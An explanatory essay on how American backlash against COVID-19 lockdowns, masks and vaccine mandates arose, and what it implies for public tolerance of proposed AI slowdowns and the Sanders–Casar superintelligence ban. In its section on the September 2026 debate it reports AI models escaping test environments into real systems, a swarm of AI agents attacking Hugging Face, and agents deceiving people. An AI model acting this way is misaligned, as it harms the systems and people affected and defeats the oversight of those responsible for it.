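# Backlash against COVID-19 restrictions and public tolerance for precautionary AI policy

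## What was restricted in the pandemic, and what is proposed for AI

When COVID-19 spread across the world in early 2020, most governments closed schools and businesses and ordered people to stay at home. Later they required masks and vaccination. Few people alive had experienced such restrictions in peacetime. Most people accepted the first measures, but within months attitudes had begun to split by party, above all in the United States, and a backlash set in. Backlash means organised or widespread resistance to a measure after its adoption, and it can include non-compliance, votes, laws or lost trust.

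In September 2026 the heads of several leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies asked for their own technology to advance more slowly, and two members of Congress proposed a law to halt part of it. Some commentators called the warnings a new Covid panic. The comparison matters for precautionary AI policy, which accepts known drawbacks now to reduce an uncertain but possibly very large harm from AI. If the public came to resent such policy as many Americans came to resent lockdowns, it might not last long enough to do any good.

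### Pandemic measures in the United States

A lockdown is a legal order to stay at home, or to close businesses and schools, to slow infection. A mandate requires a personal act, such as wearing a mask or getting vaccinated, and penalizes or excludes people who don't comply. State governors issued most American lockdowns. On 16 March 2020, President Donald Trump's administration published guidelines titled "15 Days to Slow the Spread", which it later extended to the end of April, but these were only advice. On 19 March, Governor Gavin Newsom of California issued the first statewide stay-at-home order. By the end of May, 42 states and territories had issued one.

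| Measure | Who ordered it | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay-at-home orders | Governors, some counties and cities | March–April 2020 | Mostly May–June 2020; California brought regional orders back from December 2020 to January 2021 |
| Business closures | Governors and local health officers | Mid-March 2020 | Phased reopening from late April 2020; some capacity limits lasted until mid-2021 |
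| School closures | Governors and school districts | Mid-March 2020, nationwide by 25 March | August 2020 in some states; spring or autumn 2021 in many large cities |
| Mask mandates | Governors and cities; the federal government for planes, trains and buses | April 2020; federal transport rule February 2021 | Hawaii ended the last statewide rule in March 2022; a federal judge struck down the transport rule in April 2022 |
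| Vaccine mandates | President Joe Biden's administration, some states and cities, many employers | Mostly August–November 2021 | The Supreme Court blocked the rule for large employers in January 2022; federal rules for soldiers, civil servants and health workers ended during 2023 |

The word "lockdown" covers very different experiences. To one American it may mean six weeks at home in the spring of 2020, and to another it may mean more than a year in which a child had no ordinary school day. Several states, including South Dakota, never issued a stay-at-home order.

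The harm was quick and easy to see. Unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to almost 15% in April. Workers who served customers in person were hurt first, along with parents whose children were suddenly at home. In late March, Congress covered part of the loss with a relief law of about $2.2 trillion, which included cheques of up to $1,200 per adult.

Other countries went further. England had three national lockdowns between March 2020 and the spring of 2021. In early 2022, Austria passed a law requiring nearly all adults to be vaccinated, but suspended it within weeks and repealed it that summer.

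### The slowdown debate of September 2026

Calls to slow AI began before 2026, but several security failures that summer strengthened them. Two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, announced about a week apart that their models had escaped test environments and entered real computer systems. The worst case was in July, when a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

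On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. In a post that Revkin reprinted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026), Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). The warning reached more than 100 million people overnight, as Huamani reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with it.

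Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive published a plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. First, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second reason was the Hugging Face attack. It did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

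Amodei's plan has three steps, and he expects each to be harder than the last. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of other leading developers.

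Amodei said that "pacing does not mean halting". He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now wants more time because he thinks current models do show those dangers, and that another year or two of study could reduce the risk a good deal. His argument depends on whether researchers would learn enough in that time.

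Other company heads were divided, as Huamani reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI supported pacing and promised evaluators the same access. Elon Musk, who founded the developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct and left the details open. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing but did not want a handful of companies to control it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that each company already has the responsibility and incentive to train its models safely, with legal liability if it fails. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used for advanced AI, wanted no new laws and trusted market forces.

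Aidan Gomez, head of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, had a different complaint. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes him as objecting that a few powerful companies from one country would set the limits for everybody, helped by a waiver from competition law. The objection has some force, since nearly everyone in this debate has money at stake, including the executives who asked for restraint.

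Trump rejected calls to slow AI. On 13 September he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). The next day he wrote that AI taking over the world was a "HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (ABC News, 2026) also reports his main practical argument, that limits on American companies would hand the lead to China. At the United Nations on 22 September, he again opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

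### The Sanders–Casar bill

The most far-reaching proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They announced it on 3 September, before Coxon's resignation, and unveiled it on 23 September. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited promises that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each made at some point to stop or delay development if their models outpaced their safeguards. In the sponsors' view, none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise.

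The bill has a permanent part, which bans superintelligence, and a temporary one. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, AI that could easily be modified to do so, or AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Most writers reserve the term for systems well beyond human ability, but this definition also covers systems that only match it.

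The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. AI agents had already deceived people in that summer's incidents, so the clause, read literally, could cover products that companies already sell. But Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems.

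The temporary part would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written safety rules. The pause has no fixed end date in the sponsors' summary. After it ended, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. Individuals who broke the rules would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, a task Sanders compared to Ronald Reagan's nuclear arms talks with the Soviet Union.

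Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Support was weaker among potential allies. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The bill had no number when it was unveiled, and it had not become law by early December 2026.

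### AI measures in order of cost

Proposals for AI range from almost free to very expensive. Voluntary standards cost the least. The bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members introduced on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, would have a federal agency publish guidelines for the safe use of AI agents. The news site Common Dreams notes that companies could ignore the guidelines.

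**Testing before release** costs more because it takes expert staff, computing power and time, and developers pay first. Hassabis has proposed a standards body to test for national-security risks, and he expects the industry to fund it. Huamani and Chan quote Altman conceding that safety measures of this general kind "have significant costs", though he thinks they are well worth it. Customers would notice little except a later release.

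**Licensing** is stricter, since a company may not proceed until a regulator agrees. The approval rules in the Sanders–Casar bill are a form of licensing. Small firms and newcomers would probably suffer first, because large developers can pay for lawyers and withstand delays.

**Limits on data centres**, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, would spread the cost beyond the AI companies. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new centres until federal safeguards were in place (Noor, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*). Microsoft, Google and others were putting billions of dollars into such projects, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Moratorium Introduced by Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez* (2026). Construction workers, chip makers and suppliers of building materials would lose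 business early. Stocks slipped on 14 September at the prospect of a slower build-out, ABC News reported. Some people who live near planned sites would welcome the limits.

**A development pause** is a temporary halt, by agreement or by law, to building AI systems more capable than today's. It would first hurt the leading developers and their investors. The timing would be awkward for them because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI had postponed its sale beyond 2026. The greater harm would come later, to people who are harder to identify. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a year's delay would mean deaths that AI could have prevented, and a pause would be justified only if it prevented something worse.

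**A ban on superintelligence** would make that loss permanent, at least for benefits that only such a system could bring. Companies whose value depends on the hope of building one would bear losses immediately. Everyone else would give up something they have never had, which makes the loss easy to overlook and very hard to estimate.

The order is rough, because a licensing office that never granted a licence would amount to a ban, and a two-month pause might well be less of a burden than a two-year data-centre moratorium. None of these measures would require members of the public to stay at home, cover their faces or take an injection. They would directly bind companies and the people who work for them.

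### Approval, compliance and survival

Public tolerance of an AI restriction can mean that people approve of it, which surveys can measure, or that those subject to it comply. In the pandemic these were often the same people, though someone could favour a mask mandate and still not wear a mask. With AI they would mostly be different people, since the public would judge the restriction as voters but only a small number of companies would have to comply with it.

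The last is whether the measure survives a change of government, which public approval does not guarantee. On 15 January 2022, his first day as governor of Virginia, Glenn Youngkin signed an order that let parents exempt their children from school mask rules, although opinion in the state had not suddenly changed. AI policy has already had a similar reversal. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI oversight when he returned to office in January 2025, and he did not issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026.

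Reversals of this kind are more likely when a question divides the parties. Issue polarization is a widening gap between the views of different parties' supporters on a policy question. It can happen while overall support stays flat. Suppose 60% of each party's voters favour a rule, and a year later 80% of one party's voters and 40% of the other's favour it. If the parties are the same size, total support is still 60%, but one party may now want to repeal the rule.

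An elite cue, a signal from a party leader or other trusted figure about which position supporters should take, can open such a gap. Trump's "HOAX" post was a clear example, but Republicans who take their lead from Musk received the opposite cue in the same week.

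## How pandemic restrictions became a party question

Americans' concern about COVID-19 differed by party before any governor had ordered closures. In late January 2020, 38% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans were very concerned about the outbreak, according to Morning Consult's *One Year and 400,000 Deaths*, a review of the firm's own polls. That gap was small by American standards, but a year later it had grown to 30 points.

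Four explanations for the widening partisan gap have received most of the attention. Party leaders may have given their supporters opposing cues. The virus may have hit Democratic areas harder, giving Democrats more reason to worry. Restrictions may have cost more for people who could not work from home. Public health experts may have lost many people's trust through their own conduct. More than one of these can be true, but they have different implications for AI policy. Party leaders could split the public over almost any policy, but lost wages would cause a similar split only if a policy cost people months of pay.

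### From March 2020 to the vaccines

In mid-March 2020, only 36% of U.S. adults expected the virus to be a major threat to daily life in their community (Pew Research Center, 2021). By the end of the month, two-thirds of Americans, including majorities in both parties, saw it as a significant crisis. Governors of both parties closed schools, and most ordered people to stay at home.

Agreement on lockdowns began to break down in April. On 17 April, a day after his administration published a plan for gradual reopening, Trump tweeted "LIBERATE MINNESOTA!" and, within minutes, the same for Michigan and Virginia. All three states had Democratic governors, and protesters had been demanding an end to stay-at-home orders. But Republicans were not simply following Trump. Five days later he publicly criticized Georgia's Republican governor, Brian Kemp, for reopening too early.

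Masks followed a similar course. On 3 April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which had been telling healthy people they did not need masks, recommended cloth face coverings in public. Trump announced the new advice and added that he did not plan to follow it. He first wore a mask in front of cameras in July.

School reopening became a party question that same month. In late June the American Academy of Pediatrics had urged districts to aim to have children physically present in class. Trump then demanded that schools open and threatened to cut funding for those that did not. Within days the Academy and the teachers' unions issued a joint statement stressing that the decision should rest on evidence, not politics. The Academy still held that children were better off in school, but reopening was now associated with Trump.

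*Partisan Differences in Legislators' Discussion of Vaccination on Twitter* covers 14,519 vaccine tweets that state and federal legislators sent between February and mid-December 2020. Republicans wrote more than Democrats about the speed and success of vaccine development, which Trump's administration had funded through Operation Warp Speed. But by autumn 2021, about nine in ten Democrats had received at least one dose, compared with roughly six in ten Republicans.

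### How large the gap was

Phone location data show what people did in 2020 more reliably than surveys do. In *Polarization and public health*, Allcott, Boxell and colleagues (2020) used data from about 45 million devices to count visits to shops, restaurants and other public places in each county between late January and mid-July. They compared counties by Trump's share of the 2016 vote, controlling for state policy, local cases and deaths, population density, age, income, occupation and weather.

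In the week of 6 April, a county where Trump won about 81% of the vote (the 90th percentile) would have had 11.5% more visits than one where he won about 41% (the 10th percentile), all else equal. The estimated gap was widest in the week of 11 May, at 15.2%. No similar gap appeared in 2019 with the same controls.

The party gap was much smaller than the fall in visits that the counties shared. Visits across the country had fallen by 64% by the week of 6 April, and the party gap was only 6.5% of that fall. In mid-May it was 15%. People in very Republican counties also stayed at home, but somewhat less and for a somewhat shorter time.

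Allcott and colleagues also surveyed 2,000 adults in early April. Strong Democrats said they had cut their contact with other people by 72%, and strong Republicans by 68%. Their beliefs differed more. Strong Democrats put the chance of catching the virus within a month without distancing at about 60%, and strong Republicans at about 50%. Strong Democrats predicted that the country would confirm about 231,000 new cases in April, and strong Republicans predicted about 174,000. Both forecasts were far too low, as the true number was over 800,000. Half of the participants could win money for an accurate forecast, and the gap was no smaller among them, so the answers were probably not just expressions of party loyalty.

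Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky (2021) measured the gap even earlier. For *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes in the early stages*, they surveyed 3,000 adults between 20 and 23 March 2020, when many Americans were in their first week of lockdown. After adjusting for age, income, education, state and other factors, they found that Democrats were 17 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say they were avoiding contact with others, 12 points more likely to say they were avoiding gatherings and 9 points more likely to say they were washing their hands more often. They also used a statistical procedure to choose the best predictors of answers to 38 questions about behaviour, worry and policy. Being a Democrat was chosen 31 times, and having only a high school education, the next most common predictor, 17 times.

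Republicans were more supportive than Democrats of limiting international travel, and the parties did not differ on limiting travel within the country. Republicans were not against restrictions as such, so it would be wrong to read the March gap as a dispute between people who valued freedom and people who valued safety.

Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky surveyed the same people six times, ending in March 2021, and drew on the results for their book *Pandemic Politics* (2022). The gaps in health behaviour grew quickly in the first months. Views of Trump accounted for almost all of these gaps, and being a conservative or a Republican added little once the researchers controlled for those views. This is a correlation, but it is more specific than saying that Republicans resisted.

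### Local danger and unequal costs

New York and other heavily Democratic cities suffered first in the spring of 2020, so part of the raw gap was a sensible response to different levels of danger. When Allcott and colleagues controlled for local health, economic and weather conditions, the gap shrank substantially but did not disappear. In the March survey, the number of cases and deaths in a person's county did not predict their answers to any of the 38 questions.

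Local danger also does not explain why the partisan gap in caution lasted. If Republicans had been more relaxed only because the virus had not reached them, the gap should have narrowed as it spread to them. *A tale of two pandemics* (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, 2023) combined phone data with 13,334 survey responses from April 2020 to mid-February 2021, by which time severe waves had passed through many Republican states. The gap persisted, even among people at heightened risk of dying from the disease.

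Unequal hardship is a more serious explanation for the party split, but the evidence doesn't support it. Office workers kept their salaries and worked from home, while waiters lost their jobs and warehouse workers went on working in person. If this inequality had produced the split, people's own losses should have predicted their views better than party did. *Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2026) describes a study of 6,383 American adults in which party predicted support for restrictions more strongly than a lost job or lost wages. In the March 2020 survey, party also mattered more for nearly every behaviour than the difference between a family income of $50,000 and one of $150,000. The exception was changing travel plans, which richer people were more likely to have done.

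The workers hurt most by the measures did not always oppose them. A critical care physician from a hospital system north of Boston wrote in Boston Review that working-class people and people of colour were more in favour of closing schools. The virus was killing them at high rates, and they feared that a child would bring it home to a sick parent or grandparent.

Lost wages measure only part of the burden that restrictions imposed. Nevada let casinos reopen on easier terms than churches in 2020, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene. This was a heavy burden for regular churchgoers, who lean Republican, and questions about income would not detect it. So unequal burdens may well have contributed to the party split because people valued different things, even if differences in lost income contributed little.

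### Leaders' cues and the Canadian contrast

Democrats and Republicans in Congress emphasized different things from early in the pandemic. Green and colleagues (2020) found that a computer could identify a member's party from the text of their pandemic tweets 76% of the time, compared with about half the time for random guessing. *The Partisan Impact on Local Government Dissemination of COVID-19 Information* summarizes their results as showing that Democrats wrote more about threats to public health and American workers, while Republicans wrote more about China, business and reopening the economy. *Meaningful messaging* (Box-Steffensmeier and Moses, 2021) also found clear party differences in tone, and that tone affected how far a message spread.

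Still, the difference in topics does not show that the parties gave opposing instructions, since a Republican who tweeted about loans for small businesses was not telling anyone to socialise. To show that cues changed behaviour, researchers need to compare people who heard different messages for reasons unrelated to their politics. Allcott and colleagues cite three studies that come close to this. Each used nearly random differences in exposure to news programmes and found that people distanced less if they had been watching sources that played down the risk.

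Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky showed a national sample endorsements from each party and messages from Trump between 21 and 23 March 2020, but neither had a statistically significant effect on a wide range of health behaviours (*Partisan endorsement experiments do not affect mass opinion on COVID-19*, 2021). This does not fit well with a simple account in which supporters wait for instructions from their party. One more message in a survey may have added nothing because everyone had already been hearing from Trump about the virus for two months. But the same result would also be expected if political cues did not matter much. A later experiment with 12,955 people in seven countries did find more support for pandemic policies when nonpartisan experts or a coalition of both sides proposed them.

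Real events offer a better test than one-line endorsements, and Canada is a natural comparison. In *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*, Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues (2020) collected 33,142 tweets posted since the start of January from 292 accounts of federal members of parliament, and read all 1,260 that mentioned COVID-19. In these tweets, no member of any party called concern about the virus exaggerated or spread false information about it, and all three main parties promoted social distancing in roughly equal proportions.

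Public opinion looked much the same. In a survey of 2,499 Canadians in early April, supporters of the Liberals, the Conservatives and the New Democrats did not differ significantly in how serious they thought the virus was or in how much they practised social distancing, after the researchers adjusted for ideology and demographics. Google searches about the virus were also no less common in towns that voted Conservative.

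Consistently left-wing Canadians did, however, rate the threat higher than consistently right-wing ones, at 0.87 compared with 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Perhaps people on the right were a little more sceptical of the danger everywhere, and American leaders turned that modest difference into a large one between parties. But Gadarian and colleagues point out that American Republicans had worried more than Democrats about Ebola in 2014, when Barack Obama was president. A general tendency on the right to take epidemics lightly would not explain that.

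Comparing the United States with Canada can't settle the matter, because Canada had fewer deaths, a less partisan press, and a Conservative party in opposition with no record in government to defend. Pew Research Center compared 14 countries in the summer of 2020 and found the United States the most politically divided over how the government had handled the outbreak. But Americans who rated the government's response were also rating their president, so their answers partly measure what they already thought of Trump.

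Merkley and colleagues wrote that partisanship did not structure the Canadian response "at least at the moment", but by the 2021 election the Liberals were campaigning on vaccine mandates that the Conservatives opposed. Early in 2022, truckers and other protesters blocked central Ottawa for three weeks over vaccine rules, and some Conservative politicians openly supported them.

### Macedo and Lee's case against the experts

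Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, political scientists at Princeton, put much of the blame on scientists, officials, academics and journalists. In their book *In Covid's Wake* (2025), they argue that these groups hid how uncertain they were, failed to weigh the costs of restrictions and shut out people who disagreed. They mainly criticize their own side. Macedo calls himself a Democrat and "fairly progressive" in an interview with him and Lee, Undark's *Did Scientists and the Media Get Covid All Wrong?* (2025).

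Their charge about uncertainty rests on what experts had written before the pandemic. Lee told Undark about a 2019 World Health Organization (WHO) report on measures against a respiratory pandemic, which rated the evidence for each one as poor. It advised against ever using contact tracing, quarantine of exposed people, border closures or screening of travellers. Within months, governments around the world had adopted these measures and told the public that they were following the science. Macedo said in a talk at Penn LDI, a health policy institute, that earlier plans had predicted that politicians would want to impose such measures to show that they were in charge. The plans urged leaders to be frank that the costs were certain and the benefits were not.

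*Professors Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee Assess the Politics of Covid* (Floyd, 2025) reprints part of the introduction to Macedo and Lee's book, in which they ask whether officials told "noble lies", simplifying the truth to keep public health messages clear. As an example of how far experts went in policing debate, they discuss an article in a journal of the American Medical Association that called for action against doctors who spread misinformation. Some of the claims the article listed as misinformation were false, but Macedo and Lee argue that others were correct or open to reasonable disagreement, including doubts about how well masks worked and the claim that recovery from infection adds to a population's immunity.

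They also see a class bias. News organizations asked epidemiologists whether they would attend a church service or a sporting event, and reported the answers as a guide for everyone. Lee objects that the epidemiologists were highly educated, could isolate at home more easily than most people, and had a profession that made them think about infection above everything else.

Critics have attacked nearly every part of this. In a forum on the book in Boston Review, O'Connor and Weatherall replied that experts had good reason to change their minds. By March and April 2020 they had new evidence that drastic measures were having an effect in places that had tried them, which seemed to contradict the older advice. That is a fair defence of the decision but not of the confidence with which people announced it, since O'Connor and Weatherall agree that the data and the models were very uncertain.

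Whether restrictions saved lives is still disputed. Macedo and Lee compared the 50 states and found no relation between strict measures and lower mortality before vaccines, but Lee told Undark, "We can't say that they didn't have an effect." A critic in Princeton Alumni Weekly called their statistical analysis too simple and estimated that the country could have averted 300,000 deaths before vaccines became widely available. Wendy Parmet, a public health lawyer, notes in *Reflections and Revisionism* (2026) that infections cross state lines, which makes it hard to credit or blame any one state's rules. Macedo and Lee answered in Boston Review that the most rigorous studies are consistent with no effect on mortality. They seem to be right on the narrower point that nobody was entitled to much certainty in 2020, since specialists still can't agree after five years.

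Parmet's more basic objection is that governors, not experts, made the decisions, and 26 of the 50 governors were Republicans. Many states reopened bars and restaurants before schools, although many public health experts argued for the reverse. Similarly, *Neoliberalism and the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Joppke, 2026) draws on leaked records from the German government's own disease institute, whose experts repeatedly questioned school closures and suggested looser rules. German schools nonetheless closed for 38 weeks in total. Politicians who overruled their advisers could still claim to be following the science, and the experts took the blame.

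Both Parmet and a legal scholar writing on the blog Balkinization (*Macedo and Lee's "In Covid's Wake" (long post)*, 2025) find it strange that a book about pandemic politics has so little on Trump. Macedo and Lee's stated reason is that other Western democracies made similar mistakes under other leaders. That is a reasonable answer for a book about bad policy, but a poor one if the subject is party division, which varied widely between countries with similar policies.

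### Masks, protests and the Great Barrington Declaration

Even people sympathetic to the experts concede that they made some errors. In late February and early March 2020, the Surgeon General and Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist, discouraged the public from wearing masks. Fauci later said officials had worried that hospital staff would run short of them. People who had taken the earlier advice to mean that masks didn't work could fairly feel misled. Parmet, who is otherwise critical of the book, lists these statements among the clear errors.

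The protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd caused another dispute. In early June more than 1,000 health professionals and students signed an open letter supporting the demonstrations as vital to public health, arguing that racism also shortens lives. They advised protesters to wear masks and keep their distance, but said their support did not extend to all gatherings, specifically not to protests against stay-at-home orders. A virus spreads the same way whatever people are marching for, and many who had missed a funeral that spring concluded that the rules depended on the protesters' politics.

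The Great Barrington Declaration of 4 October 2020, by Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, proposed that people at low risk should live normally and build up immunity through infection while society protected the vulnerable. Four days later Francis Collins, who ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), privately called the three "fringe epidemiologists" and asked Fauci and others for a "quick and devastating" published rebuttal. An essay for the Civitas Institute, by writers who had requested the NIH's records under freedom of information law, describes a "barrage of vilification" against people who were restating standard pandemic advice.

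The Declaration's scientific claims have held up poorly. Jonathan Howard, a neurologist who treated COVID-19 patients, points out in Science-Based Medicine that the Declaration predicted herd immunity within three to six months. No country has reached it. (His review is openly hostile, and he read only the book's chapter on the Declaration.) Parmet adds that over 176 million Americans had some condition that put them at high risk, far too many to shelter separately. She also calls Collins and Fauci's efforts to quell the debate troubling. The proposal was probably unworkable, but Collins, as head of the NIH, the country's main funder of medical research, should not have tried to discredit the people who made it. One of them, Bhattacharya, has been NIH director since 2025.

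### What the order of events can and cannot show

The party split existed before these episodes, so none of them can have started it. Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky found that it existed by 20 March 2020. The CDC changed its mask advice two weeks later, the open letter about the protests came in June and the Declaration in October. The 2019 WHO report that Macedo and Lee discuss is earlier, but hardly any voters had heard of it.

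Canada's chief public health officer, Theresa Tam, also advised healthy people against wearing masks, then reversed that advice on 6 April 2020. Schools and businesses closed there too, and office workers had the same advantage over waiters and warehouse staff. Yet Canada had no comparable split between parties that spring. The clearest difference between the two countries was what their politicians said. This suggests that leaders' cues were the main reason the American gap opened when it did, although differences in the press and in trust in government may also have contributed.

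Cause and effect are much harder to separate after the first months. Trump announced the experts' reversal on masks and his own refusal to wear one at the same briefing, so any American who turned against masks that week could have been reacting to either. Parmet suggests that conservatives also influenced experts. Progressives may have supported longer closures partly because conservative media were undermining milder measures such as masks. Each side could then cite the other's behaviour as a reason to harden its position, and by the autumn a survey would have found the same wide gap whichever side had moved first.

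The vaccines are the hardest case to explain if supporters simply follow their leader. Trump's administration had paid for them, Republican legislators had praised them, and Trump had been vaccinated himself. When he recommended vaccination at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, part of the crowd booed, and he quickly assured them that they had their freedoms. His supporters may by then have spent too long hearing from him and others that the danger was exaggerated, or they may have stopped believing anything that public health officials also recommended; the booing is consistent with either explanation.

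## What the backlash left behind in trust, law and public memory

Most pandemic rules had ended by 2023, but the backlash had lasting effects. Republicans still have much less confidence in scientists than they had in April 2020. More parents refuse routine vaccines for their children, and in many states governors and health officials have less power to act in an emergency. Yet most Americans tell pollsters that the main restrictions were a good idea.

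### Confidence in scientists and doctors

In April 2020, 87% of U.S. adults were at least fairly confident that scientists act in the public interest. By 2023 the share had fallen to 73%. It has since recovered a little, to 77% in the latest wave of the series, which appeared in January 2026 in Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*

April 2020 is a misleading baseline, though, because Americans' confidence in scientists had been rising before the pandemic, from 76% in 2016 to 86% in 2019, according to WTVR's *Whether you trust scientists may depend on your political party, survey says* (2019). Overall confidence is no lower now than it was in 2016.

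The share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell by 22 percentage points between April 2020 and December 2021. It has hardly moved since, even after the mandates ended and Trump returned to office, and now stands at 65%, compared with 90% of Democrats. The gap between the parties was much narrower before the pandemic. In 2019, 43% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans had "a great deal" of confidence.

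Some of this loss had little to do with science, since confidence fell between 2020 and 2023 in all eight groups that Pew Research Center asked about, including journalists, business leaders and elected officials. *The surprising truth about trust in science* reports that in an older survey, the share of Americans with at least some confidence in the scientific community has stayed above 80% since 1973, but the share with a great deal fell sharply in 2022. Many people seem to have moved from strong to moderate confidence, which is a much smaller change than rejecting science.

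Doctors appear to have lost far more trust. In *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues analysed 582,634 survey responses from more than 443,000 people. The share who said they trusted physicians and hospitals "a lot" fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024, and trust fell in every social group the researchers examined.

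That figure probably overstates the fall. Before August 2022 the survey asked whether doctors and hospitals would do the right thing in handling the coronavirus outbreak, and afterwards it asked whether they would do what is right in general. The researchers gave both versions to about 4,000 people and found a strong correlation (0.76), meaning that people who were more trusting on one version tended to be more trusting on the other. The share choosing "a lot" could still differ between the two. The survey also used paid volunteers from online panels, not a random sample, and it began in weeks when people were applauding hospital staff from their windows.

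Few of the people who stopped trusting doctors "a lot" became hostile to them. In the spring and summer of 2023, 47% of respondents trusted physicians and hospitals "some", and only 11% chose one of the two lowest answers. Trust in doctors differed less by party than trust in scientists did. About half of Democrats had a lot of trust in doctors, compared with 39% of Republicans and 36% of independents. Perlis and colleagues also examined the reasons given by 200 of the most distrustful people. The most common complaint, at 35%, was that doctors put money before patients, followed by poor or negligent care. People had such complaints long before the COVID-19 restrictions.

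Still, people who trusted physicians and hospitals a lot had about five times the odds of being vaccinated against COVID-19 as people who did not trust them at all, after adjustment for age, income and similar factors. The ratio for flu vaccination was almost the same. Among people unvaccinated at one survey, those with high trust were also more likely to have been vaccinated by the next. The link therefore cannot be due only to people losing trust because doctors pressed them to take a vaccine they did not want, although this may have happened to some people.

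More recent losses of trust have a different cause, at least in part. *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High* (Rozansky, 2026) describes surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania from April 2021 to August 2026. People's confidence in their own providers is still high, but confidence in national health institutions has declined since Trump's second term began. Critics of the pandemic response now run some of those institutions, so some of the people who recently lost trust had likely supported the restrictions. It would be a mistake to count them as part of the backlash.

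### Refusal of other vaccines

Attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines spread to vaccines in general. Trujillo, Green and colleagues (2024), in *COVID-19 Spillover Effects onto General Vaccine Attitudes*, found this spillover in both directions. People on the left and people with two or more COVID-19 doses became more favourable to vaccines in general, while people on the right and the unvaccinated became less so. LaCour and Bell (2024) point out that people had grounds for treating COVID-19 vaccines separately, since companies had developed them unusually fast and some used mRNA, a technology new to mass vaccination.

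Support also fell for requiring the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine in schools, although the vaccine had not changed and American schools had required it for decades. In 2019, 82% of adults thought schools should require it for healthy children. By December 2022, 71% did, according to a survey described in Patient Care Online's *The COVID-19 Vaccine Halo Effect*, and the share who would leave the choice to parents had risen from 16% to 28%.

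The share of kindergartners who had received their MMR doses fell from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.4% in 2025–26. A community generally needs more than 95% to stop measles from spreading, and all but 11 states are now below that level, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New CDC data shows increase in vaccine exemptions and less vaccine coverage* (2026). Medical exemptions have not increased since 2019–20, so the whole rise in exemptions comes from parents who cite religious or personal reasons. In the latest year, the share of kindergartners with an exemption from at least one vaccine grew from 3.6% to 4.2%, according to Axios' *Kindergarten vaccine exemptions rose in 2025-2026* (2026), while measles cases reached their highest level in more than three decades.

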